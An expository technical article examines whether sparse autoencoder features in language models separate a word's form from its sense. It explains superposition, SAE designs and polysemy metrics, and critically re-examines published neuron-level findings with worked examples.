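# Do sparse autoencoder features separate a word's form from its meaning?

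## Background: word forms, senses, neurons and learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are the SAE's features, and researchers hope that each one stands for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Researchers took up SAEs because the single neuron, the more obvious unit to study, often responds to several unrelated things.

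Ambiguous words can make it hard to tell whether a feature tracks a word's form or its meaning. *Word form*, or lexical identity, means which word is present, whatever it means in context. A *sense* is one of the meanings a word can have. The string "bank" can refer to a lender or to the side of a river, while "bank" and "lender" can refer to the same firm. So a feature that fires on "bank" in a news story about interest rates might be tracking the string or the lender sense, and the few examples that activate it most strongly won't always show which. Someone who switches off a supposed "finance" feature that in fact tracks the string will also disturb how the model processes text about rivers.

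### From token to vector

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each one, called its embedding. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, which then passes these vectors through a stack of similar layers.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer as a running sum. Each token position carries one vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Leaving aside normalisation and information about position, the vector after $L$ layers is

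$$x_L = e_{\text{token}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

where $e_{\text{token}}$ is the embedding, $a_l$ is what layer $l$'s attention adds and $m_l$ is what its MLP block adds.

An attention head moves information from the vector at one token into the vector at another, so an earlier "river" can change the vector at "bank". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, typically fourfold, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back down. A neuron is one coordinate of that expanded layer. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model often studied in this literature, has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons per MLP block.

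Information in the residual stream, including the token's embedding, stays there unless a later layer removes it by writing its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw only hints of neurons and heads doing this. A vector deep in the network can therefore still encode that the token is "bank", along with the information added from context.

Models like GPT-2 also process text from left to right, so the vector at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "the bank was muddy", the vector at "bank" can't reflect the word "muddy". When such a model is tested on ambiguous words, the clue therefore has to come before the ambiguous word, or the activation at that word can't show which sense is meant. BERT, a transformer that processes text in both directions, doesn't have this limit.

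### Polysemy, polysemanticity and superposition

A word is polysemous when one form has several senses. Linguists often reserve the term for related senses. *Contextual modulation of language comprehension in a dynamic neural model* (2024), for example, classifies "river bank" and "savings bank" as a case of homophony because the two senses of "bank" are unrelated. Language model researchers mostly ignore this distinction and call "bank" polysemous.

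A neuron or feature is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The word "bank" shows how the two properties can be confused. A neuron that is active for both the lender and the riverside looks polysemantic because the two concepts are unrelated, but it may only be tracking the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) set out to measure this confusion for neurons.

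The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are neurons, as overlapping directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it happening in a network small enough to inspect completely. They squeezed 20 synthetic features through 5 dimensions and asked the network to recover them:

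$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When all the features were active all the time, the network gave the five most important ones a direction each and dropped the other fifteen. When each feature was usually zero, the network stored more than five, at first by giving pairs of features opposite directions. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the bias and the ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise, so the benefit of storing more features outweighs the interference.

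A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but splits its probability evenly among three tokens for the other inputs, so the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. A neuron may therefore respond to unrelated inputs because of superposition, this kind of pooling, or a shared word form, and a list of the inputs that activate it isn't enough to tell which.

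### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If concepts are overlapping directions, then the way to find them is to look for directions and not for neurons. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The first line is the encoder. It produces $M$ numbers, one per feature, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the directions $d_i$ of the active features, each scaled by its activation $f_i(x)$, to get an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

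$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

whose first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how heavily sparsity counts. The two terms pull against each other: for a dictionary of a given size, fewer active features generally means a worse reconstruction.

An SAE's width, $M$, is its number of features, which is normally far larger than $n$. Its L0 is the average number of features active per token. A common width for GPT-2 small is 16 features per dimension, or 12,288 in all. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

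The penalty in the loss is a stand-in. What researchers want to limit is L0, but a count gives training no slope to follow, so the early SAEs penalised the sum of activations, the L1 norm. That has a side effect known as shrinkage, in which every activation comes out smaller than it should. Most of the later designs are attempts to avoid it, and they differ mainly in $\sigma$:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the L1 penalty to do the rest.
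- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the others, so L0 is $k$ by construction.
- BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so L0 is $k$ only on average.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, zeroes anything below it and leaves anything above it untouched.

TopK SAEs in this form come from Gao and colleagues. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the rule because some tokens have more to describe than others. Their SAE used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. JumpReLU SAEs come from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), who in *Jumping Ahead* use the L0 count as the training penalty and estimate the slope that the count doesn't provide. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists fourteen designs. All four designs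 above are still in use. For example, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK.

The loss does not refer to words or meanings. The autoencoder learns a direction because it helps lower the squared error while keeping few features active, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a person would call that direction a concept.

### Sparse codes before and after transformers

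The idea of pulling senses out of a vector with a sparse dictionary is older than SAEs on language models. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked with static word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single vector learned from the company it keeps. Their claim was that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had:

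$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

Under their model of how text arises, each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. They tested this by creating ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented token throughout the corpus, and trained a vector for each new token. With ten such pairs, the trained vector and the predicted sum had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, enough to replace about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity stayed above 0.7.

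To recover the senses without knowing them in advance, Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to find about 2,000 directions such that every word's vector is a combination of at most five of them. The five directions for "tie" were close to words about clothing (trousers, blouse), league seasons, drawn matches (goalless, equaliser), wiring and opera singers. The last is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the fifth direction often is, and sometimes the fourth. Still, when tested on picking a word's true senses from a list of 20, the method scored 65% precision and 75% recall, about as well as non-native speakers of English.

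This is weak evidence that sparse dictionaries capture meaning rather than form, because Arora and colleagues kept the number of directions far below the number of words so that words would have to share them, and none could be reserved for "tie". A modern SAE has no such restriction, and a wide one has more features than the model's vocabulary has tokens. SAEs also encode a different kind of vector. A static vector averages over every use of a word, so its code includes all the word's senses, while a transformer's vector represents one occurrence, so its code should ideally include only the sense used there.

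Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended dictionary learning to transformers. They fitted one dictionary to the vectors from all the layers of a 12-layer BERT so that they could follow a single entry, which they call a "transformer factor", from layer to layer. The factors that peaked in early layers usually corresponded to one word in one sense. In the clearest example, a factor fires at layer 0 on any use of "left", including the left hand and the left wing of a party. By layer 2, "left" means departing in most of the factor's strongest examples, and by layer 4 it does in all the examples they show. The same entry thus tracks the word at layer 0 and something close to a sense a few layers later.

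Yun and colleagues checked this against the Brown corpus, in which human annotators marked each word's part of speech. Using only this factor's activation at layer 4, a simple classifier identified whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. That's impressive for a single number, but telling verbs from non-verbs is easier than telling the lender sense of "bank" from the riverside sense, since both are nouns and the surrounding grammar offers little help. Some of the other examples also fit their labels less well. The factor for "light" is labelled with the noun's definition, the thing that makes objects visible, but one of its three listed contexts describes a light-brown Volkswagen, where "light" refers to a shade of color.

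Two papers that appeared within weeks of each other in 2023 introduced SAEs proper to language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained them on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from examples and then predict its activations on new text from the description alone. SAE features scored higher than the raw coordinates and several standard decompositions in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and had nearly disappeared by the last layer.

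Many of the features responded to form. Of the first five features in one layer-1 dictionary, one was described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" and another responded mainly to the number 5. Other features fired only on apostrophes, but in different contexts. One mostly affected the prediction of a following "s", another fired in "I'll" and "they'll", and a third fired in "don't" and "wouldn't".

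Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion MLP activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One author, working blind, rated features and neurons for interpretability on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

The researchers were surprised by how many features respond to one token in one kind of context. Their smallest dictionary already had a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the odds of words like "denominator" and "remainder". A wider dictionary had a separate feature for "the" in writing about machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. One of the large dictionaries had over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the".

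Features that respond to a token within a particular topic aren't obviously sense features. "The" means much the same thing in a proof as in a paper on classifiers, though the topic and the likely next word differ. A feature for "bank" in financial news would look exactly like a sense feature but might also just pair a token with a topic. It isn't clear that there's a sharp line between the two kinds of feature, because a word's sense and its topic so often go together.

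Narrow dictionaries, by contrast, had many features that fired on every instance of a single token and on nothing else. Bricken and colleagues found this odd and discussed it as an apparent bug, because the model could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which, without using its MLP. They attribute it to feature splitting: the model has many features for a token such as "P" in different contexts, and a dictionary without room for them all merges them into one.

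Researchers shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in a transformer, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many single-token features still appeared, for tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature", while the remaining features made little sense. An SAE can thus find a feature that picks out one word in a network that has learned nothing about words, so such a feature would be weak evidence about how the trained model handles them.

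### Why one dictionary should contain both kinds of feature

The loss measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the whole vector, and the identity of the current token appears to be a large part of that vector. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, compared the residual-stream vectors at the end of 38,000 prompts with the vectors that single tokens produce when preceded only by a start marker. The similarity was very high in every model and layer they tried. Cosine similarities between residual-stream vectors tend to be high anyway, so the ranking is probably better evidence. The single-token vector for the prompt's own last token was often nearly the closest of all the single-token vectors.

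Reconstructing common tokens and short phrases well also reduces an SAE's training loss more, because they appear in training data far more often than any particular long context. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a popular set of GPT-2 small SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

Suppose the vector at "bank", in a sentence about loans, is $3u + s$, where $u$ is a direction for the word and $s$ is a direction for the financial meaning. Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles. The 3 is made up, to give the word the bigger share. Leaving out $u$ adds 9 to the squared error and leaving out $s$ adds 1, so a dictionary with room for only one of them has a lower error if it keeps $u$.

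A larger dictionary can rebuild the vector exactly in two ways. It can hold $u$ and $s$ as separate entries. The entry for $u$ is a *word-identity feature*, which fires for "bank" in all its senses and for no other word, and the entry for $s$ is a *meaning feature*, which also fires for "lender". Both are active here, so L0 is 2 and L1 is $3 + 1 = 4$. Alternatively, the dictionary can hold one entry that points along $3u + s$. This is a *word-sense feature*, which fires only for "bank" in the sense of a lender, and it gives an L0 of 1 and an L1 of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$.

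The combined entry does better on both counts, whatever the two shares are, but no other word or sense can use it. Separate entries cover $V$ words and $C$ meanings with $V + C$ features, whereas combined entries may need one for every pairing that occurs. So narrow dictionaries should tend to have separate features for words and for meanings, and wide ones should tend to have features for words in particular senses. Bricken and colleagues saw roughly this when they widened their dictionaries. Pure token features and pure context features often split into features for a token in a context.

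## Deciding what would count as separation

A dictionary that separates form from meaning needs both word-identity features, such as one for "bank", and meaning features, such as one for the idea of a lender. Most tests check for only one of these, and a dictionary that has both can still score badly on some common metrics. So it's worth settling the criteria and working out what a perfect dictionary would score before looking at results.

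### Four kinds of sentence pair

Ait Hou and Hwa compare the activations at a target word in two sentences. The sentences may or may not share the word, and may or may not share the sense, which gives four conditions. If the first sentence is "She asked for a loan at the bank", the second could be any of these:

| Condition | Word | Sense | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL | same | same | He opened a savings account at the **bank** |
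| PS | same | different | The canoe drifted towards the **bank** |
| SYN | different | same | She repaid her debt to the **lender** |
| CL | different | different | The choir rehearsed in the **church** |

The labels stand for same lemma (SL), polysemy (PS), synonym (SYN) and cross-lemma (CL), where a lemma is a word's dictionary form. Overlap should be highest in SL and lowest in CL. In PS only the word is shared and in SYN only the meaning, so comparing their overlap shows whether the word or the meaning matters more.

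The main measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activation vectors. With each label standing for the average similarity in that condition, the *lexical contribution ratio* is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{PS - SYN}{SL - CL}$$

Suppose that sharing a word adds $w$ to the overlap, sharing a sense adds $s$, and the two effects simply add up. Then $PS - CL = w$, $SYN - CL = s$ and $SL - CL = w + s$, so

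$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{w - s}{w + s}$$

The ratio runs from −1, when only meaning matters, to 1, when only word form matters. Zero means that the two contribute equally. An $R_{\text{lex}}$ of 0.6 means that word form accounts for 80% of the range, because $w$ is then four times $s$. This assumes that the two contributions are additive, in which case $SL - PS - SYN + CL$ should be zero. Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction of less than 0.04 in every model.

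### Sorting features one at a time

$R_{\text{lex}}$ describes a whole vector, but the question about SAEs concerns single features. The same four conditions can sort those too. Take a feature that is active on "bank" in the sentence about the loan, and check whether it is also active on the target word in each possible partner:

| Kind of feature | SL | PS | SYN | CL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-identity | active | active | silent | silent |
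| Word-sense | active | silent | silent | silent |
| Meaning | active | silent | active | silent |
| Remainder | active | active | active | active |

This table sorts features by whether they fire for one word or many, and for one meaning or several. Features in the remainder fire for many words with many meanings. They include features that track grammar or position in the text, and *dense features*, which fire on a large share of all tokens. Some real features won't fit any row. For example, a feature might fire on "bank" in both senses and on "lender", but not on "church".

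A test that uses only same-word pairs covers just the SL and PS columns, so it can't distinguish a word-sense feature from a meaning feature, or a word-identity feature from a dense one.

Activations also vary from sentence to sentence, so "active" and "silent" need a numerical rule. Ait Hou and Hwa use Cohen's d, the gap between a feature's mean activation in sense A and in sense B, divided by its typical spread within a sense:

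$$d = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two means, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the square root of the average variance of the two senses, with each variance weighted by that sense's number of sentences minus one. A feature is *sense-blind* if it fires for both senses and d is below 0.5. It is *sense-selective* if d is above 2. Anything in between belongs to neither group.

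The *collision ratio* summarises this for an ambiguous word. A feature counts as active for the word if it fires in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense, and

$$\text{collision ratio} = \frac{\text{active features that are sense-blind}}{\text{all active features}}$$

Both cut-offs for d can misclassify features. If a feature is either on or off and never fires for the riverside sense, it has to fire in more than two thirds of the lender sentences before d passes 2, assuming equal numbers of sentences for each sense. A feature exclusive to one sense can therefore fail to count as sense-selective. The 0.5 cut-off is unreliable for small samples. Ait Hou and Hwa have about ten sentences per sense on average. With that many, and normally distributed activations, a feature with no preference for either sense would still score above 0.5 more than a quarter of the time.

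A bigger problem is that a low d doesn't show that a feature tracks word form. Ait Hou and Hwa find that feature 5132 in a GPT-2 small SAE is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and conclude that it encodes lexical form. But it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so its activation is very weak evidence of which word is present, and it belongs in the remainder. To show that a feature tracks word form, a researcher has to compare its activation across words as well as across senses. Ait Hou and Hwa do this for neurons, ranking what they call form detectors by how steadily each one fires on a word and how selective it is for that word over others.

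The opposite mistake is to conclude that a feature ignores meaning because it fires on only one token. A feature that fires only on "bank" might fire at strength 5 for lenders and 1 for riversides, or only for lenders. Either feature would pass any test of whether it is specific to one token, even though its activation depends on meaning. Bricken and colleagues found real features, for "the" in mathematical prose, that are both specific to a token and sensitive to context.

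### What a perfect dictionary would score

A small example shows how the scores behave when the right answer is known. Let every activation vector be $2u + s$, where $u$ is a direction for the word and $s$ a direction for the sense. All the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so each vector has a squared length of $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. Two uses of "bank" in different senses share only the word part, which gives a dot product of 4 and a cosine of $4/5 = 0.8$. "Bank" and "lender" share only the sense part, for a cosine of $1/5 = 0.2$. SL is 1 and CL is 0, so

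$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{0.8 - 0.2}{1 - 0} = 0.6$$

A perfect dictionary for these vectors has one feature for each word and one for each sense. Across sentences about lenders and riversides, "bank" activates the word feature, the lender feature and the riverside feature. With a little noise added so that the denominator of d isn't zero, the word feature has a d near 0 and the other two have values far above 2. One of the three active features is therefore sense-blind, so the collision ratio is 33% even though the separation is complete. Removing the word feature would reduce the ratio to zero, but the dictionary would then have no feature for the word.

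$R_{\text{lex}}$ doesn't detect the separation either. The feature activations at "bank" are 2 and 1, along perpendicular directions, so the cosines between activation vectors are the same as those between the original vectors, and the ratio is still 0.6. It would also be 0.6 for neurons that each mixed word and sense, if their axes were a rotation of the feature axes. A high $R_{\text{lex}}$ shows that word form makes up a large part of the activations, but not whether individual units separate it from meaning.

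Another score comes from Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. Their test, PS-Eval, looks only at the strongest feature at the target word in each of two sentences. That feature should be the same if the word has the same sense in both, and different if it doesn't. The table gives the scores of four possible dictionaries for the example, with equal numbers of same-sense and different-sense pairs for PS-Eval:

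| Features in the dictionary | Active on "bank" | Sense-blind | Collision ratio | $R_{\text{lex}}$ of the features | PS-Eval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per word and one per sense | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.6 | 50% |
| One per word in each sense | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| One per word only | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| One per sense only | 2 | 0 | 0% | −1 | 100% |

Only the first dictionary has separate features for form and meaning, but its PS-Eval accuracy is no better than chance. Its word feature is always the strongest, with an activation of 2 against 1 for the meaning feature, so every different-sense pair counts as a failure. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may reflect something other than the word's meaning. They also point out that an SAE with random activations would get near-perfect specificity (the share of different-sense pairs with different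 strongest features), because two uses of a word would almost never have the same strongest feature.

The choice of overlap measure can also change the answer. Ait Hou and Hwa also use Jaccard overlap, the number of units active in both sentences divided by the number active in either. If any nonzero feature counts as active, PS and SYN are both 1/3 for the first dictionary, so $R_{\text{lex}}$ drops from 0.6 to 0 because Jaccard overlap doesn't account for the word feature being twice as strong. The two effects are also no longer additive, so $R_{\text{lex}}$ can't be read as a division between word and sense.

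Good evidence of separation would therefore be two sets of features at the same word, one that stays active in PS pairs and turns off in SYN pairs, and another that does the reverse. No single ratio in the table establishes this.

### Where the test sentences come from

With real sentences, someone has to decide which uses of a word share a sense. Most datasets rely on WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups synonyms into sets called synsets, one per concept. Its distinctions are often very fine. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, note that the noun "star" has eight senses, two of which are celestial bodies that differ mainly in whether they are visible from Earth at night. They put human accuracy at about 80% for fine-grained senses and 90% for coarse ones.

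Ait Hou and Hwa take their sentences from SemCor, a part of the 1960s Brown corpus in which annotators marked words with WordNet senses. They removed verbs such as "be" and "have", whose senses are largely grammatical, and required the two senses of each word to be far apart in WordNet's hierarchy. That left 407 words. Only 251 of them had a synonym with enough sentences in SemCor for the SYN condition, so $R_{\text{lex}}$ is based on fewer words than the PS condition.

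Sharing a synset doesn't guarantee that two words mean the same thing in two particular sentences. Word similarity is a matter of degree and shifts with context, so Armendariz, Purver and colleagues (2019) set out to collect graded ratings of word pairs in context for *CoSimLex*, instead of yes-or-no labels.

"Different sense" is also a matter of degree. Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, wrote sentences that mostly differ in one word, such as "He saw a furry bat" and "He saw a wooden bat", and asked 77 people to rate how related the two uses were, from 0 to 4. The median rating was 4 for uses in the same sense, 2 for different but related senses, such as "lamb" the animal and the meat, and 0 for unrelated senses, as with "bat". A PS condition that mixes related and unrelated senses averages over quite different cases.

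Both kinds of blur raise $R_{\text{lex}}$. In the worked example, if the sense directions of "bank" and "lender" have a cosine of only 0.5, SYN falls to 0.1 and $R_{\text{lex}}$ rises to 0.7. If the two senses of "bank" also have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, PS rises to 0.9 and $R_{\text{lex}}$ to 0.8. Neither change affects the word's share of the vector. Ait Hou and Hwa's distance requirement reduces the second problem but not the first.

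PS-Eval draws its pairs from Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, each labelled by whether the word has the same sense in both sentences. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) built WiC from example sentences in WordNet and two other dictionaries, and dropped pairs whose senses were close together in WordNet. People agreed with the labels on 80% of the kept pairs and 57% of the dropped pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Because both sentences contain the same word, WiC covers SL and PS but not SYN or CL.

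WiC also doesn't specify how fine a difference in meaning counts. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models on new WiC-style pairs with fine-grained senses. Annotators reviewed 140 answers scored as wrong against the labels, and judged the model to be right in 76 of them. In many of the other errors, the model drew a finer distinction than the label did. With "club", for example, a model distinguished a social club from a decision-making body, while the label covered both as an organised group. An SAE with separate features for those two uses would lose points for the same reason, though it may describe the model accurately.

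CoarseWSD-20 avoids most of these disputes. Loureiro and colleagues chose 20 nouns with two to five clearly different senses each, and used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to label the sentences. Human accuracy was at least 96% for every word except "bass" (90%) and "club" (86%). However, some words are badly unbalanced. The training sentences for "bank" include 1,061 about lenders and 46 about riversides, and a classifier that always answers "lender" is right on 95% of the test sentences. The text is in lower case, so "apple" the company and "apple" the fruit have the same form. In ordinary text, GPT-2 would often use different tokens for "Apple" and "apple", so the two would no longer share a form.

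### The clue has to come before the word

To test a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, a dataset needs good labels and sentences in which the clue to the target word's sense comes before the word. In many WiC sentences, the clue comes after it. In "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river", the words that settle the sense follow "bed". In "Justify the margins", the target word comes first, so the model has no earlier context to use.

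A test will count such cases as failures to separate senses. PS overlap rises towards SL, and SYN overlap falls towards CL. If every clue in the worked example came after the word, $R_{\text{lex}}$ would be 1 and every active feature would be sense-blind, however well the model handled the word after processing the whole sentence.

This may matter for the SemCor results, since 62% of Ait Hou and Hwa's words are verbs. An English verb's meaning often depends on the object that follows, as in "broke the promise" and "broke the glass". Ait Hou and Hwa found a smaller gap between SL and PS for verbs than for nouns at every layer of GPT-2. Late clues would produce this difference, but the senses of verbs may also be harder to tell apart. They report no significant correlation between $R_{\text{lex}}$ and a word's position in the sentence, which is somewhat reassuring, but a word that comes late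 can still precede its clue.

The simplest remedy is to choose sentences in which the clue to a word's meaning comes before the word. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied the left-to-right Pythia models with the RAW-C sentences. They used only the nouns, which come right after their clue ("marinated lamb", "friendly lamb"), and this left 504 of the 672 sentence pairs. For a later test, they included verbs by rewriting the sentences to put the clue first, as in "The promise was broken".

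Another option is to read the activation at the end of the sentence. *RSD* (Jin, 2026) compared this with reading it at the word itself in GPT-2, using AUC to measure how well distances between activations sorted WiC pairs into same and different senses (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering). For "drive", the AUC rose from 0.58 at the word to 0.89 at the end, but "drive" had only three same-sense pairs. For "give", it fell from 0.88 to 0.63. The last token has its own identity and may carry information about the rest of the sentence, so such a fall isn't surprising, and this method loses the word form that the test is supposed to measure.

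In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) give the model the whole text twice and take activations from the second copy, where each word follows a complete copy of the text. They tested this on Mistral-7B with sentences that begin identically and then diverge. The activations over the shared opening are identical on the first pass. On the second pass, they were usually closer for sentences with similar endings than for sentences with different ones. Repeating the text keeps the target word in place and gives it the full context, but the model can predict much of the second copy by copying the first, so the features active there may not be the ones it uses on ordinary text.

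## The neuron finding to be checked

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that many neurons look polysemantic only because the inputs that activate them share a word. Their evidence about whole activation vectors holds up well, but their results on single neurons are weaker, mainly because several experiments lack a control.

### Overlap between whole vectors

Ait Hou and Hwa recorded MLP activations at the last token of each target word in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, activations overlapped more for one word used in two different senses (PS) than for two words with the same meaning (SYN), and $R_{\text{lex}}$ stayed above zero at every layer. In GPT-2, $R_{\text{lex}}$ fell from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last. If the effects of word and sense are additive, word form's share of the range fell from 87% to 65%. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, $R_{\text{lex}}$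 averaged 0.45 over the 80 layers, a share of about 73% under the same assumption.

Because SemCor's text dates from the 1960s, they repeated the test on Wikipedia sentences from CoarseWSD-20. PS again exceeded SYN at every layer of the three models tested. They describe GPT-2's ratios as a close match to those from SemCor, but the Wikipedia ratios run from 0.98 to 0.57, and the last-layer value is about twice SemCor's. The direction of the effect seems robust, but its size depends a lot on which words and sentences are used.

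Many of the 407 words have no usable synonym, so Ait Hou and Hwa also checked whether those that do are typical. They found no significant difference in the gap between SL and PS between words with and without a synonym. This gap measures the effect of sense, since SL and PS pairs both share the word and differ only in whether they share the sense, but Ait Hou and Hwa treat it as the core of the lexical effect. Their second ratio, $(PS - CL)/(SL - CL)$, is a better check because it needs no synonyms and equals $w/(w+s)$ when the two effects are additive. Computed on all 407 words, it follows a similar course through the layers.

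Every use of "bank" starts from the same embedding, so the network may not do anything to produce this overlap. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore also computed $R_{\text{lex}}$ on the raw token embeddings, where SL and PS should be about equal. The ratio there is below 1, rather than 1, because synonyms' embeddings are somewhat more alike than those of unrelated words.

| Model | Token embeddings | First layer | Lowest layer |
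|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 |
| BERT-base | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |

They conclude that the network amplifies the effect of word form beyond what it inherits. That is true only in the first layer of the left-to-right models, and in five of the six they compared, the margin over the embeddings is between 0.015 and 0.031. By the second layer, GPT-2 has fallen to 0.629, well below its embeddings. The results after the first layer fit a simpler account, in which the embedding supplies the word's identity, the residual stream carries it forward, and the context gradually adds information about the sense. This means that the overlap is mostly left over from the input. It doesn't refute the main claim, because a neuron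 that reads an inherited signal still responds to word form.

High overlap in late layers also doesn't prove that the model no longer distinguishes the senses. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed the residual stream of GPT-2 small at ambiguous words. For words with unrelated senses, the average cosine distance between the two uses rose from 0.069 in early layers to 0.215 in middle layers, then fell to 0.167 in late ones. The KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions, which measures how much the two distributions differ, kept growing, from 2.1 to 10.7 to 16.5. Some of this has little to do with sense, because in sentences such as "The bank of the river was muddy" the clue comes after the target word. Still, the result shows that cosine similarity can miss differences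 that affect the model's output.

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so these results could hold whatever the individual neurons do. But the axes aren't entirely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the native coordinates of different models line up slightly better (average correlation 0.27) than randomly rotated ones (0.25).

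### Counting sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa computed Cohen's d between the two senses of each word for every neuron. In GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium, BERT and ELECTRA, between 0.49% and 0.88% of the neurons in a layer were sense-selective, with d above 2. The first layer of Pythia-1B had the highest share, at 1.80%. They take this to mean that a very small group of neurons encodes sense.

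Some neurons will pass the cut-off by luck, and with few sentences luck matters a lot. For two senses with $n$ sentences each, d corresponds to a t statistic of

$$t = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

with $2n - 2$ degrees of freedom. The words in the study have between 5 and 15 sentences per sense. With 5, a d of 2 gives $t = 3.16$, and about 1.3% of neurons with no preference would exceed that if their activations were normally distributed. In a GPT-2 layer of 3,072 neurons that makes about 41, more than the 22 to 27 that Ait Hou and Hwa found for the average word. With 10 sentences per sense, the chance rate drops to about 0.03%, or one neuron per layer.

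The average is 10.3 sentences per sense, so most of the sense-selective neurons may well be real, but that depends on how the sentences are distributed across words. If half the words had 5 sentences per sense and half had 15, chance alone would produce a rate of about 0.67%, close to the reported one. Any such calculation is rough, because neuron activations are far from normally distributed.

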